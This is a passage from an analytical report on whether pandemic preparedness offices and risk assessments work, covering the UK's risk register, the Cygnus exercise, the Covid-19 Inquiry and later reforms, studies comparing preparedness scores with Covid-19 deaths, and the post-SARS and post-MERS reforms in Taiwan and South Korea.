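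At a U.S. congressional hearing, a House member cited an estimate by Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus task force, that the best possible mitigation measures could have saved more than 130,000 lives in 2020 and early 2021. The estimate concerns the government's policies during the pandemic, not the closure of the directorate, and a surviving directorate might not have persuaded Trump to adopt those measures.

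The 2009 closure may also have done harm. The White House had no dedicated health security office during the 2014 Ebola response, which CSIS describes as sluggish at first and costly. Cameron calls it formidable. Both descriptions could be right if the response started slowly and finished strongly, and a standing office would have been most useful at the start.

The effect is even harder to isolate for 2025 and 2026. While the pandemic office was empty or nearly so, the United States had a record measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship and a foodborne parasite that sickened thousands of people. But measles spreads mainly where too few people are vaccinated, which a coordinating office cannot quickly change. In the same period, the country left the WHO, cancelled vaccine research and cut staff at its health agencies. It would also be unfair to compare the response to the Marburg outbreak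 of 2024, when the office was fully staffed, with the response to the Ebola outbreak that began in 2026, when it was empty, because the Ebola outbreak is so much larger.

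## Whether official risk assessments lead to preparation: the United Kingdom

Unlike most White House pandemic offices, Britain's central unit lasted long enough to show what a permanent one could achieve. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat opened in the Cabinet Office in 2001, after fuel protests, severe floods and an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease, and was still operating when Covid-19 arrived. It also ran a national risk assessment, which ranks the emergencies the country may face by likelihood and impact. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, used the words "gold standard" about the assessment in January 2023. He also noted that officials had put a pandemic in the top tier of risks but expected a new coronavirus to cause up to 100 deaths.

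Britain had both a lasting office and years of warning about pandemics, so it is a good test of whether risk assessments lead to preparation.

### How the system works

Each risk has a lead department, such as the health department for pandemics and the energy department for power cuts. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, a Cabinet Office progress report from July 2026, each risk also has a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the emergency. The lead department assesses how likely the risk is over the next two to five years and how much harm it would do, and expert panels review the result. The full results form the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the government publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register.

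The Cabinet Office also identifies consequences that the scenarios share, such as a large number of deaths, and checks whether the country could cope with them. In 2026 it assessed 23 response capabilities in this way. Departments and Local Resilience Forums (groups of councils, emergency services and health bodies) use the scenarios to write their plans, so the scenarios affect preparation more than the scores do. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) stresses that such scenarios are not predictions, but a planner with a limited budget will find it hard to justify preparing for anything worse.

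The scores suit ordinary emergencies better than catastrophes. In the 2023 register, the highest of the five impact scores for deaths began at 1,000 deaths, so an accident that killed 2,000 people and a disease that killed 20 million would both have scored five. The lowest likelihood score covered every chance below 0.2 per cent. RAND estimated that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, which is a chance of about 0.03 per cent in a five-year period, so it would get the same likelihood score as an event a thousand times rarer.

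The government has renamed its central unit more often than it has changed the unit's job. In 2022 it split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into a Resilience Directorate for long-term work and a COBR Unit for crises, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers meet in an emergency. In 2025 it merged them again as the COBR Directorate. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript from July 2026, still lists Roger Hargreaves as director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Japan's new agency instead separated planning from emergency response. Because one British directorate now does both, each new crisis may interrupt its planners, though they may also learn more from it.

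### Two diseases and two worst cases

Before 2020 the health department had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for "emerging infectious diseases", which included new coronaviruses. The influenza scenario in the 2019 assessment assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of them would die. For a population of 65.6 million, that comes to

65.6 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 820,000 deaths

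The scenario for emerging diseases was much smaller. An official risk sheet published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) puts deaths at 200 and the likelihood at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20. Covid-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

Officials estimated only 200 deaths in the worst case because they based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002, according to a sheet from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They expected cases among returning travellers, their families and close contacts, with some spread to hospital staff. They noted that nobody had observed sustained spread in the wider community, but acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about how often a new infection might become capable of it.

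The official scenario was a reasonable forecast of the most likely outcome, since SARS infected only a handful of people in Britain and killed none of them. But it was far too mild as a worst case. If there was a 1 per cent chance that a new coronavirus would escape control and kill 200,000 people, that alone would add 2,000 expected deaths, ten times the number in the scenario.

In one version of the sheet, also from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials gave emerging diseases three out of five for impact and four for likelihood, and rated the risk "High" overall. A minister who read only the rating would have thought the department was taking the risk seriously, but the planners were preparing for pressure on a few hospitals.

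By 10 February 2020 the government's scientists were comparing the new virus with the influenza scenario. The SAGE secretariat (2020), in *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV*, put the new disease's fatality rate at 1 to 3 per cent, close to the 2.5 per cent in the influenza scenario. But the new disease took much longer to cause symptoms, five days on average and sometimes 14, compared with the one to three days planners had assumed for influenza. A longer delay gives officials more time to find an infected person's contacts and isolate them before they infect others.

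The 2011 influenza strategy treated attempts to stop a new pandemic virus as a waste of resources. That view is defensible for influenza, which spreads too quickly for contact tracers to keep up, but it was poorly suited to a coronavirus and left Britain unable to test and trace on a large scale. On 12 March 2020 the government stopped routine testing outside hospitals and care homes, largely because it could not do enough tests.

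### What the government did after Exercise Cygnus

The mistake about coronaviruses doesn't fully explain the gaps in Britain's preparation, because the country was not fully prepared for influenza either. In October 2016 the government tested its influenza plans in a three-day exercise called Cygnus, with more than 950 participants. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people, so nobody rehearsed keeping the disease out or stopping it early.

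Peters, in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*, quotes the final report as saying that preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The report called for a single account of how the whole response would work, draft laws to relax ordinary rules, and a better understanding of how the public would react. It also called for services to be able to find extra staff and beds quickly, particularly in social care.

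The government acted on some of this. In 2017 it set up a board to improve readiness for pandemic influenza, and officials drafted an emergency bill. The bill saved time in March 2020, when the government used it as the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Work on social care went more slowly. From late 2018, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic planning, and the board stopped meeting for about a year.

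Councils, which are responsible for much of social care, could not fill the gap because they did not know about it. Peters reports evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that central government kept the lessons of Cygnus secret from them. The Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation* is dated 26 June 2020, so officials were still accounting for those lessons more than three years after the exercise.

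Health officials had also held a smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment, all of which mattered in 2020. Some people in the health system therefore knew what a coronavirus would require, but they could find little in the official worst case to support an argument for a large budget.

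### Two inquiries and the government's replies

According to Resilience First (2021), Arbuthnot's House of Lords committee reported in December 2021 that the government's approach to risk was centralised and opaque and had left Britain vulnerable. The committee called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, much as *Future Proof* had proposed that summer. The office would publish independent analysis of how well prepared the country was.

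The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with "the spirit" of the report. In Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of the committee says that the government had accepted all but two of the recommendations, appointed a head of resilience and set up a directorate. In Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, also pointed to stronger lead departments and a new sub-committee of the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that deals with security. But the government did not appoint a Chief Risk Officer, which was the most important recommendation. A witness later complained to a committee of the UK Parliament that nobody with enough power outside a department was overseeing the officials responsible for a risk such as a new pathogen.

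The first part of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, on preparedness, drew on more than 200 witness statements and 68 witnesses at public hearings (NHS Providers, 2024). According to the Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded in July 2024 that too many bodies shared the work of preparing, that the method of assessing risk was flawed, and that the 2011 strategy was out of date and too rigid. She also found that the government had neglected systems for testing, tracing and isolating people, and had not fully learned from exercises. Ministers, she concluded, heard too narrow a range of scientific advice and often failed to challenge it.

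Hallett thought better preparation would have avoided some of the human and economic harm, but the summary doesn't estimate how much. By her account, the government misjudged one danger and did not finish preparing for another, so a better risk assessment would have helped only with the first.

She wanted the recommendations to work together. The table compares the main ones with what the government had done by the end of November 2026.

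| The Inquiry's recommendation | Progress |
|---|---|
| Simpler structures, with one senior ministerial committee | A National Security Council sub-committee covers resilience, but the House of Lords still finds the system fragmented |
| Cabinet Office leadership of emergencies that affect the whole country, in place of a lead department | The Cabinet Office shares responsibility, and lead departments remain |
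| Risk assessment with several scenarios for each risk | Method under review, with changes from 2027 |
| A national pandemic exercise at least every three years | The exercise took place in autumn 2025 |
| Outside experts to challenge official thinking | One pilot, in December 2025; no full programme by July 2026 |
| An independent statutory body for preparedness | No such body exists |

Hallett notes in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* that the government replied in January 2025, within the six months she had allowed. In a July 2025 update, the UK Government cited nine publications, including strategies, guidance and a website, as evidence of its determination. Some may prove useful, but none of them adds hospital beds or testing laboratories.

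Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to take over from the lead department when an emergency is too large for one ministry. A speaker in Hansard's *Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025) said the government's plan seemed to keep the lead departments that the Inquiry wanted to abolish for such emergencies. Hargreaves told the National Resilience Committee that the government had instead adjusted the model after Covid-19 to give the Cabinet Office "co-ownership". This keeps the health department's expertise at the centre of a pandemic response, but it could also leave two bodies each expecting the other to act, which is close to the confusion Hallett criticised.

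### The Resilience Action Plan after one year

The government published its Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, told MPs that resilience was partly "a measure of insurance", according to Hansard. The Cabinet Office's report a year later is the best official account of the plan's results, but the Cabinet Office is assessing its own work and often lists new promises alongside finished measures as progress.

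The UK government says it has introduced "five Chief Resilience Officers" to lead preparations in five areas of England, but in the same sentence it says that recruitment for the last post is still under way. These are local posts, separate from the national Chief Resilience Officer that the House of Lords now wants.

The largest completed measure is Exercise Pegasus, the biggest pandemic exercise in British history. Ministries, the devolved governments and local forums took part over three main days. The exercise covered containing the disease, which Cygnus had left out, as well as coping with it. Early findings went into a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, published in March 2026, with improvements due by 2030.

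The full report on the exercise is late by the Inquiry's standard. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Hallett wanted governments to publish their findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The Cabinet Office aims to publish its report in winter 2026, about a year after Pegasus. Officials can act on lessons before publishing them, but the delay makes it harder for anyone outside government to check whether they have.

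The risk assessment itself has improved. Before Covid-19, the pandemic scenario was based on influenza, but planners must now consider all five main ways a disease can spread. The Cabinet Office's *Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease* lists them as respiratory spread, blood (including sexual contact), close contact, food and water, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The worst case on that page is still a regional epidemic that begins abroad, but the register now has a separate entry for pandemics of any kind. The government is also reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, which would address the mistake about coronaviruses. The earliest changes will come in 2027, more than seven years after Covid-19 appeared.

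Officials have also checked their capabilities more thoroughly. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team challenged the government's ratings of its 23 response capabilities. Another programme has tested local forums on subjects from flooding to excess deaths. The Cabinet Office says it is dealing with the weaknesses it found, but the national assessment is internal, so the public does not know what those weaknesses are.

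The government's 2023 strategy on biological risks aims to make Britain resilient to them by 2030. The Cabinet Office reports progress on all 15 of the strategy's outcomes and expects to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028. The reported progress is hard to assess without details of each project, because "progress" can mean anything from a first meeting to a completed laboratory. The Cabinet Office has also published an approach to biosurveillance, the routine search for signs of dangerous diseases. The 2025 plan promised more than £1 billion for a network of biosecurity centres, which would add laboratories.

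The government has published only some of its spending on the rest. It is giving the five areas with Chief Resilience Officers a further £3.5 million in 2026–27, an average of £700,000 each. It will also spend up to £2.5 million supporting civil society groups in England between October 2026 and March 2029. More than 4,500 civil servants have trained in crisis management since 2023. The Cabinet Office's progress report gives no staff number or budget for the COBR Directorate, so readers cannot use it to compare the directorate with Japan's agency of 352 people.

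Much of the plan has yet to be carried out. The government intends to hold a national exercise on home defence in 2027, and to finish a review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the main law on emergency planning, by March of that year. The plan's discussion of AI mentions jobs, cyberattacks and fake videos, but not an accident with an advanced system. The AI Security Institute is responsible for testing such systems.

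### The House of Lords report of November 2026

A second Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, described the government as apparently complacent and the country as underprepared in *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November after a nine-month inquiry. It found dozens of plans and committees that mostly do not connect with one another. Most plans deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut, although one emergency can cause others. For example, a cyberattack might cause a power cut that then stops transport and empties the shops.

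The Lords committee's main recommendation on leadership is a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer at the rank of permanent secretary, the most senior grade in a ministry. *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), a consultant's summary, adds that the minister would lead a sub-committee of the National Security Council and that each department would have a Head of Preparedness. The committee also wants a single strategy within six months and a yearly statement to Parliament by the prime minister, according to *Lord's committee warns of UK's grave unreadiness for emergencies* (Scottish Legal News).

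The Security Minister, Dame Angela Eagle, had argued against a separate minister four months earlier. She told the committee that if risks are becoming more connected, it helps to have one minister who covers terrorism and organised crime as well as resilience. She also preferred to leave planning to people who know each sector than to give it to an organisation that has to be ready for everything "without having any of the specialist knowledge". Her brief covers both the Home Office and the Cabinet Office. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Hansard, an MP complained that even the Security Minister's broad portfolio came nowhere near covering the full range of threats.

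Hargreaves warned that if the government made local forums separate legal bodies, councils and emergency services would pass their responsibilities on to them. The same could happen with a national minister for resilience. But the health department had clear responsibility for pandemics before 2020 and still left work unfinished, so keeping responsibility where it is does not guarantee preparation either.

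The new posts would probably not have saved the work that followed Cygnus. A Chief Resilience Officer could have objected when officials moved from pandemic planning to Brexit, and told the prime minister which work would stop. The prime minister might still have put Brexit first, because its deadline was certain, while a pandemic was only a possibility. A yearly statement to Parliament might have done more, because a government would have had to admit publicly that the influenza board had stopped meeting.

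The government normally answers a Lords report within two months, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027, and none is known as of early December 2026. On 26 November it published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), a 79-page document on what each department must do. The guidance keeps the lead department model and describes the Cabinet Office's leadership role in catastrophes that affect the whole system. The government had already promised the guidance for that autumn, so it is not a reply to the committee, but it suggests that ministers have no plans to abandon the model.

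### When an assessment changes what a government does

The British assessment led to preparation for influenza. The government spent more than £400 million on Tamiflu, an antiviral drug, and stockpiled protective equipment. One department could buy, store and count these supplies, and they matched the official scenario. Tamiflu did not work against the coronavirus that came instead, and the stockpile had no gowns, which hospital staff needed in large numbers. The government's advisers had recommended in 2019 that it buy gowns.

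Preparation was weaker when it required several organisations to change how they worked. Extra capacity in social care depended on the health department, councils and private care homes, and the high score for pandemic influenza did not lead them to create it. For coronaviruses, the low estimate of deaths probably did discourage preparation, because a department that expected 200 deaths had no reason to build a national testing system.

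The supply of antibiotics shows that knowledge can improve without a matching change in policy. Hargreaves told the committee that the government's understanding of supply chains had improved greatly in five years. The committee found that Britain imports 80 per cent of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China, and that its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025, the year of the Resilience Action Plan. When the committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, welcomed what she took to be a plan to restore production, Eagle denied having said there was one.

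Ministers may have good reasons to leave production abroad. Hargreaves pointed out that supply chains across several countries can be cheaper, and sometimes more resilient, than production at home. If ministers weighed those advantages against the danger and accepted the danger, the assessment informed their decision even though nothing visible has changed. Without seeing the advice and the costs, an outsider cannot tell whether they did this or merely postponed the decision.

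The change of method planned for 2027 offers a better test. Most risks rise in the rankings after something bad has happened, so it is hard to tell whether the government responded to the event or to the risk's new score. A change of method may move some risks up without any such event. If ten of the register's roughly 90 risks rose for this reason, researchers could compare what departments spend on those ten over the next three years with what they spend on similar risks whose scores stayed the same. If spending on the ten rose faster, the assessment would be part of the reason. If it did not, better assessments would be unlikely to help without stronger pressure on ministers.

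The comparison would need care, because lead departments score their own risks. A department could have reason to score its risk high to attract money, or low to avoid the cost of preparing. Researchers would also need figures that the government does not publish, especially its year-to-year ratings of the 23 response capabilities. The Lords committee's proposal to publish Britain's performance against NATO's seven standards for civil preparedness would supply some of this information. Even a summary of each rating, without the secret details, would show whether the weaknesses officials found in 2026 remained in 2029.

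## Whether better-prepared countries fared better in Covid-19

Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, so researchers can compare well-prepared countries with badly prepared ones instead of judging from a single government's record. The comparison matters for every kind of unit, because it hardly matters which office organises preparation if preparation did not reduce deaths.

At first, preparedness seemed a poor guide to how countries would fare. In October 2019, an international ranking of preparedness put the United States first and Britain second. By the end of 2020, each had reported more than 1,000 Covid-19 deaths per million people, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had reported about five.

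### How the two measures are scored

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranks 195 countries, scoring each from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and researchers from The Economist's consultancy arm (NTI, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*, 2019). The researchers use public evidence to answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether a country has a plan for health emergencies. Each country's score is a weighted average of six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers wider conditions such as effective government, inequality and public confidence.

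The average score on the 2019 Global Health Security Index was 40.2. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports 83.5 for the United States and 77.9 for Britain, though the United States came only 19th on risk environment. The index's country profile, *United States*, shows full marks for laboratory systems and emergency planning but zero for exercising response plans. The American health department had held the Crimson Contagion exercise that year but had not published the results, which may explain the zero. The index uses only public documents, so outsiders can check the scores, but it rewards plans on paper and misses abilities that nobody has written about.

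In the WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a government first assesses itself, then a team of outside experts visits and agrees the scores with local officials. They score about 50 indicators from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity), in 19 areas such as laboratories, surveillance and vaccination. More than 100 countries have taken part. According to Think Global Health, the evaluations are meant to help a country find its most critical gaps. The WHO did not design them to rank countries, and the single score researchers use is an average that others calculated later.

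*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that the two measures largely agree, with a correlation of 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no straight-line relationship. In the first half of 2020, countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per head. The correlation between scores and deaths was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, whereas it should be negative if preparation saves lives.

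### The Lancet study and the evidence on trust

The most influential study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died, since a country may be good at stopping infections but bad at treating patients, or the reverse.

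The researchers first adjusted for background conditions, most of which governments cannot easily change. For infections, these included season, altitude, population density and national income. For the share of infected people who died, they included age, as well as body weight, smoking and air pollution, which health policy can influence. Age alone explained 47 per cent of the variation between countries in this share. The researchers then tested 12 preparedness scores, including parts of both measures, and found no meaningful link with either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but low adjusted rates of infection and death.

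Trust predicted a country's infection rate better than preparedness did. Countries where more people told surveyors that "most people can be trusted" had fewer infections, and so did countries with more trust in government and less corruption. If the relationship were causal, and every country had at least as much trust between people as Denmark, the world would have had about 40 per cent fewer infections. The same calculation for trust in government gives 13 per cent. This is probably because people are more willing to stay at home or wear a mask if they believe the officials who ask them to and expect their neighbours to do the same. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people. Trust was not linked to the share of infected people who died.

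These effects are large, but Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not designed to find causes. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic began, and a government may have earned their trust by handling it well. Trust between people is also lower where inequality and corruption are high, so it is hard to tell which of the three matters. About 61 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The infection figures are estimates from a model, and for Afghanistan the plausible range was 507 to 1,111 infections per 1,000 people.

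Even if trust is the cause, it isn't clear what an office for catastrophic risk could do about it. The team recommends spending on communication and work with local communities, both of which a health agency can do. Raising general trust in a country to Denmark's level would take far longer than any preparedness plan.

### How age and missing deaths can reverse the result

Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people than to young ones, and countries with high preparedness scores tend to be rich and have older populations. This can make a well-prepared country look worse than a badly prepared one even if it protects everyone better. In an invented example, two countries have a million people each, and at every age the risk of dying in the prepared country is half that in the unprepared one.

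| | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 800,000 | 950,000 |
| Death rate under 65 | 0.1 per 1,000 | 0.2 per 1,000 |
| People 65 and over | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Death rate at 65 and over | 5 per 1,000 | 10 per 1,000 |
| Total deaths | 80 + 1,000 = 1,080 | 190 + 500 = 690 |

The prepared country has 57 per cent more deaths only because it has four times as many old people. If a sample included many such countries, preparedness would correlate positively with deaths even though preparation halves the danger.

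The remedy is to compare each country's deaths with the number to expect from its age structure:

ratio = actual deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (people in the group × a standard death rate for that age)

If the unprepared country's death rates are the standard, its own ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1. At those rates, the prepared country would have had 160 + 2,000 = 2,160 deaths. It had 1,080, so its ratio is 0.5, which correctly shows the halved risk.

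Differences in death reporting also make better-prepared countries look worse by comparison, because good surveillance raises both a country's preparedness score and its reported death count. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that high-income countries reported about 75 per cent of their Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan African countries about 9 per cent. At those rates, two countries that each lost 1,000 people per million would report 750 and 90 deaths per million.

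The results also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the larger European Union countries and Britain, which have fairly similar populations and records. The correlation between scores and deaths was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the odd early results largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that began sooner in developed countries.

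Adjusting for age makes less difference when the countries compared are similar. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, made this adjustment for a selection of countries with detailed death records, and their ranking hardly changed. It matters most in worldwide studies, which compare countries as different as Japan and Niger.

### What the later studies found

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared 183 countries' GHS Index scores with their excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. To adjust for age, it divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths the country would have had at American Covid-19 death rates for each age. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before this adjustment, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. With national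 income held constant, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, or about 12 per cent of the world average of 1.79.

The result depends heavily on one set of death estimates. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so modellers have to estimate them. The study used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, and when the team switched to estimates by the WHO or The Economist, the link with the overall index disappeared. For countries that scored below 40, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on reported deaths, and cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many Covid-19 deaths as the official count. They may be right, but if modellers assume more deaths wherever health systems are weak, their estimates partly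 create the link that the researchers are looking for.

The main result also calls for caution for two smaller reasons. Once adjusted for income, it missed the strict significance cut-off the team had set because it was running 57 tests, although that cut-off is harsh for a study's central question. Three of the eight authors also worked at NTI, which helps produce the index.

The risk environment was the only category linked to lower mortality in all three sets of estimates. It measures much the same things as the Lancet study's questions on trust and corruption, so the two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that well-governed societies did better, but they differ on whether laboratories, plans and surveillance also helped.

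Members of the Lancet team objected in 2024 that such comparisons must account properly for national income, since rich countries have both higher scores and better hospitals. In the follow-up study that year, Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income differently and looked at the period before most people could get a vaccine. After correcting for unreported deaths and age, they found that a 10 per cent higher score was associated with about 16 per cent fewer deaths in the first 100 days and 10 per cent fewer in the first 300, though the margin of error on the second figure reaches zero. Both this study and the 2023 one use estimates of total deaths from the same institute.

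*The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson's summary of their December 2025 study, separates islands from other countries. Islands averaged 59 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 193 elsewhere. Preparedness scores made no difference among the 47 islands, but higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths among the 142 other countries and territories, even after the team controlled for income and corruption. In the latter group, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people would expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. That is a substantial reduction, but ten points is also a large increase, equal to a quarter of the average score in 2019. The team used the 2019 scores, so a country's actions during the pandemic could not have raised its score.

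The most recent reanalysis, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, to avoid relying on modelled deaths. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but scores had little association with it from 2022. The link mostly disappeared when the team analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. Advanced economies scored 58 on average and emerging ones 47, so a high score may just have indicated that a country was richer. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect easy to miss, and the sample contains few poor countries.

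Studies limited to countries with good death records therefore have too little variation in preparedness to show much, while studies of a wider range of countries have to rely on rough estimates for many of the deaths. This is probably why the dispute has lasted. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, repeats that studies have found no association between preparedness and outcomes, while Boyd (2026), in *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong*, considers that view a mistake based on bad early data.

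Boyd is right about the early studies, and the claim that prepared countries did worse no longer looks credible. He adds that researchers should be suspicious of results that contradict well-founded expectations, but the same applies to results that confirm them, because an analyst who corrects the data only until the expected answer appears will usually find it. On present evidence, non-island countries with higher preparedness scores probably had somewhat fewer deaths, but nobody has cleanly separated the effect of preparation from the effects of wealth and good government.

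### Taiwan's command centre after SARS

The experience of individual countries can show how a reform might have led to fewer deaths, which the correlations cannot. Taiwan is the usual example, although it has no GHS Index score because it is not a party to the International Health Regulations.

SARS killed at least 37 people in Taiwan in 2003. That April, the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about 1,000 people inside, and the central and city governments coordinated badly. The government then strengthened its infectious disease law and in 2004 opened a National Health Command Center. In an emergency it can activate a Central Epidemic Command Center, whose commander has legal authority to direct and coordinate other ministries, local governments and private organisations. Taiwan used this arrangement for the 2009 influenza pandemic and for later threats, so officials had practised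 with it before Covid-19.

On 31 December 2019, the day the Chinese city of Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. The command centre opened on 20 January 2020, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case. Within a week the government had banned the export of surgical masks and linked travel records to health insurance records, so that doctors could see whether a patient had been to China. It then rationed masks and paid for new production lines. Daily mask output rose from under 2 million in January to more than 10 million in March. Each of these measures needed several ministries to act together, and the centre's purpose was to coordinate them.

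By the end of 2020, Taiwan had reported seven Covid-19 deaths among more than 23 million people, without a lockdown. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, say the public health system Taiwan built before the pandemic made a fast, coordinated response possible.

Taiwan's geography and border closure offer a strong alternative to early action as an explanation for its few deaths. Taiwan is an island, and it barred most foreign visitors from 19 March 2020. The same study compared five places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus, namely Taiwan, Australia, China, New Zealand and Singapore. Together they had slightly fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, while other countries averaged 167 excess deaths per 100,000 people. Among islands, longer border closures were associated with lower mortality, though the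 association weakened once Boyd and colleagues allowed for corruption. New Zealand did almost as well as Taiwan despite having a much lower preparedness score than Britain and no command centre comparable to Taiwan's, so an island that closed its border in time could keep deaths low without such a centre.

Memories of SARS also helped Taiwan. Many people wore masks before anyone required it, and the vice-president, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during the SARS outbreak. A different government with the same command centre might have activated it later.

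### South Korea's disease agency and test approvals after MERS

South Korea is a better test of preparation because it relied less on closing its border. In 2015 a single traveller brought MERS home, and the disease spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government withheld the names of the affected hospitals for weeks, which angered the public and left patients unable to avoid them.

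In the reforms that followed, the government raised the head of the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the rank of vice-minister in 2016, and the agency gained an emergency operations centre and more investigators. A new law let officials use phone and payment-card records to trace infected people's movements. Another change let regulators approve a diagnostic test in an emergency before the usual full review. The agency became fully independent of the health ministry only in September 2020, so its independence cannot explain what happened in the first months of the pandemic.

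In December 2019, the agency's experts rehearsed an outbreak in which a Korean family caught an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials called in about 20 companies and asked them to develop tests. Regulators approved the first test on 4 February. Two weeks later, a large outbreak began around a church in Daegu. By mid-March, the country had tested more than 250,000 people, and daily new cases had fallen from a peak of over 900 to about 100 without a national lockdown.

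American regulators also authorised their first test on 4 February. But the test, made by the government's own disease agency, had a faulty component, and federal rules discouraged most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. The United States had full marks for its laboratory systems but was held back by a rule about who could use them, the kind of problem that South Korea had fixed after MERS. This is the most convincing link between a particular reform and a particular success, because the two countries had similar technology and authorised their first tests on the same day.

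It is less clear how many lives the tests saved. South Korea had reported about 900 deaths by the end of 2020, or 18 per million. Japan's death rate was also low, at about 27 per million, although it had no outbreak of SARS or MERS, made no comparable reforms and tested far fewer people. Widespread mask-wearing and other habits common to the region may explain part of both countries' low death rates. South Korea also has some of an island's advantages, since its only land border, with North Korea, is closed to ordinary travel. Memories of the 2015 MERS outbreak probably also made Koreans more willing to accept testing, and contact tracing that used their phone records.

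SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and in 2004 the government created the Public Health Agency of Canada in response. Yet by the end of 2020, Canada had about 400 reported Covid-19 deaths per million, fewer than Britain or the United States but more than 20 times as many as South Korea. The agency had let some of its preparations deteriorate, and its early-warning network had stopped issuing alerts in May 2019. Creating an agency after an outbreak was therefore not enough to keep deaths as low as South Korea's. Taiwan and South Korea had also kept using or rehearsing the systems they built.

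Their early success didn't last in full.

| Reported Covid-19 deaths by the end of | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | About 900 |
| 2021 | About 850 | About 5,600 |
| 2022 | About 15,000 | About 32,000 |

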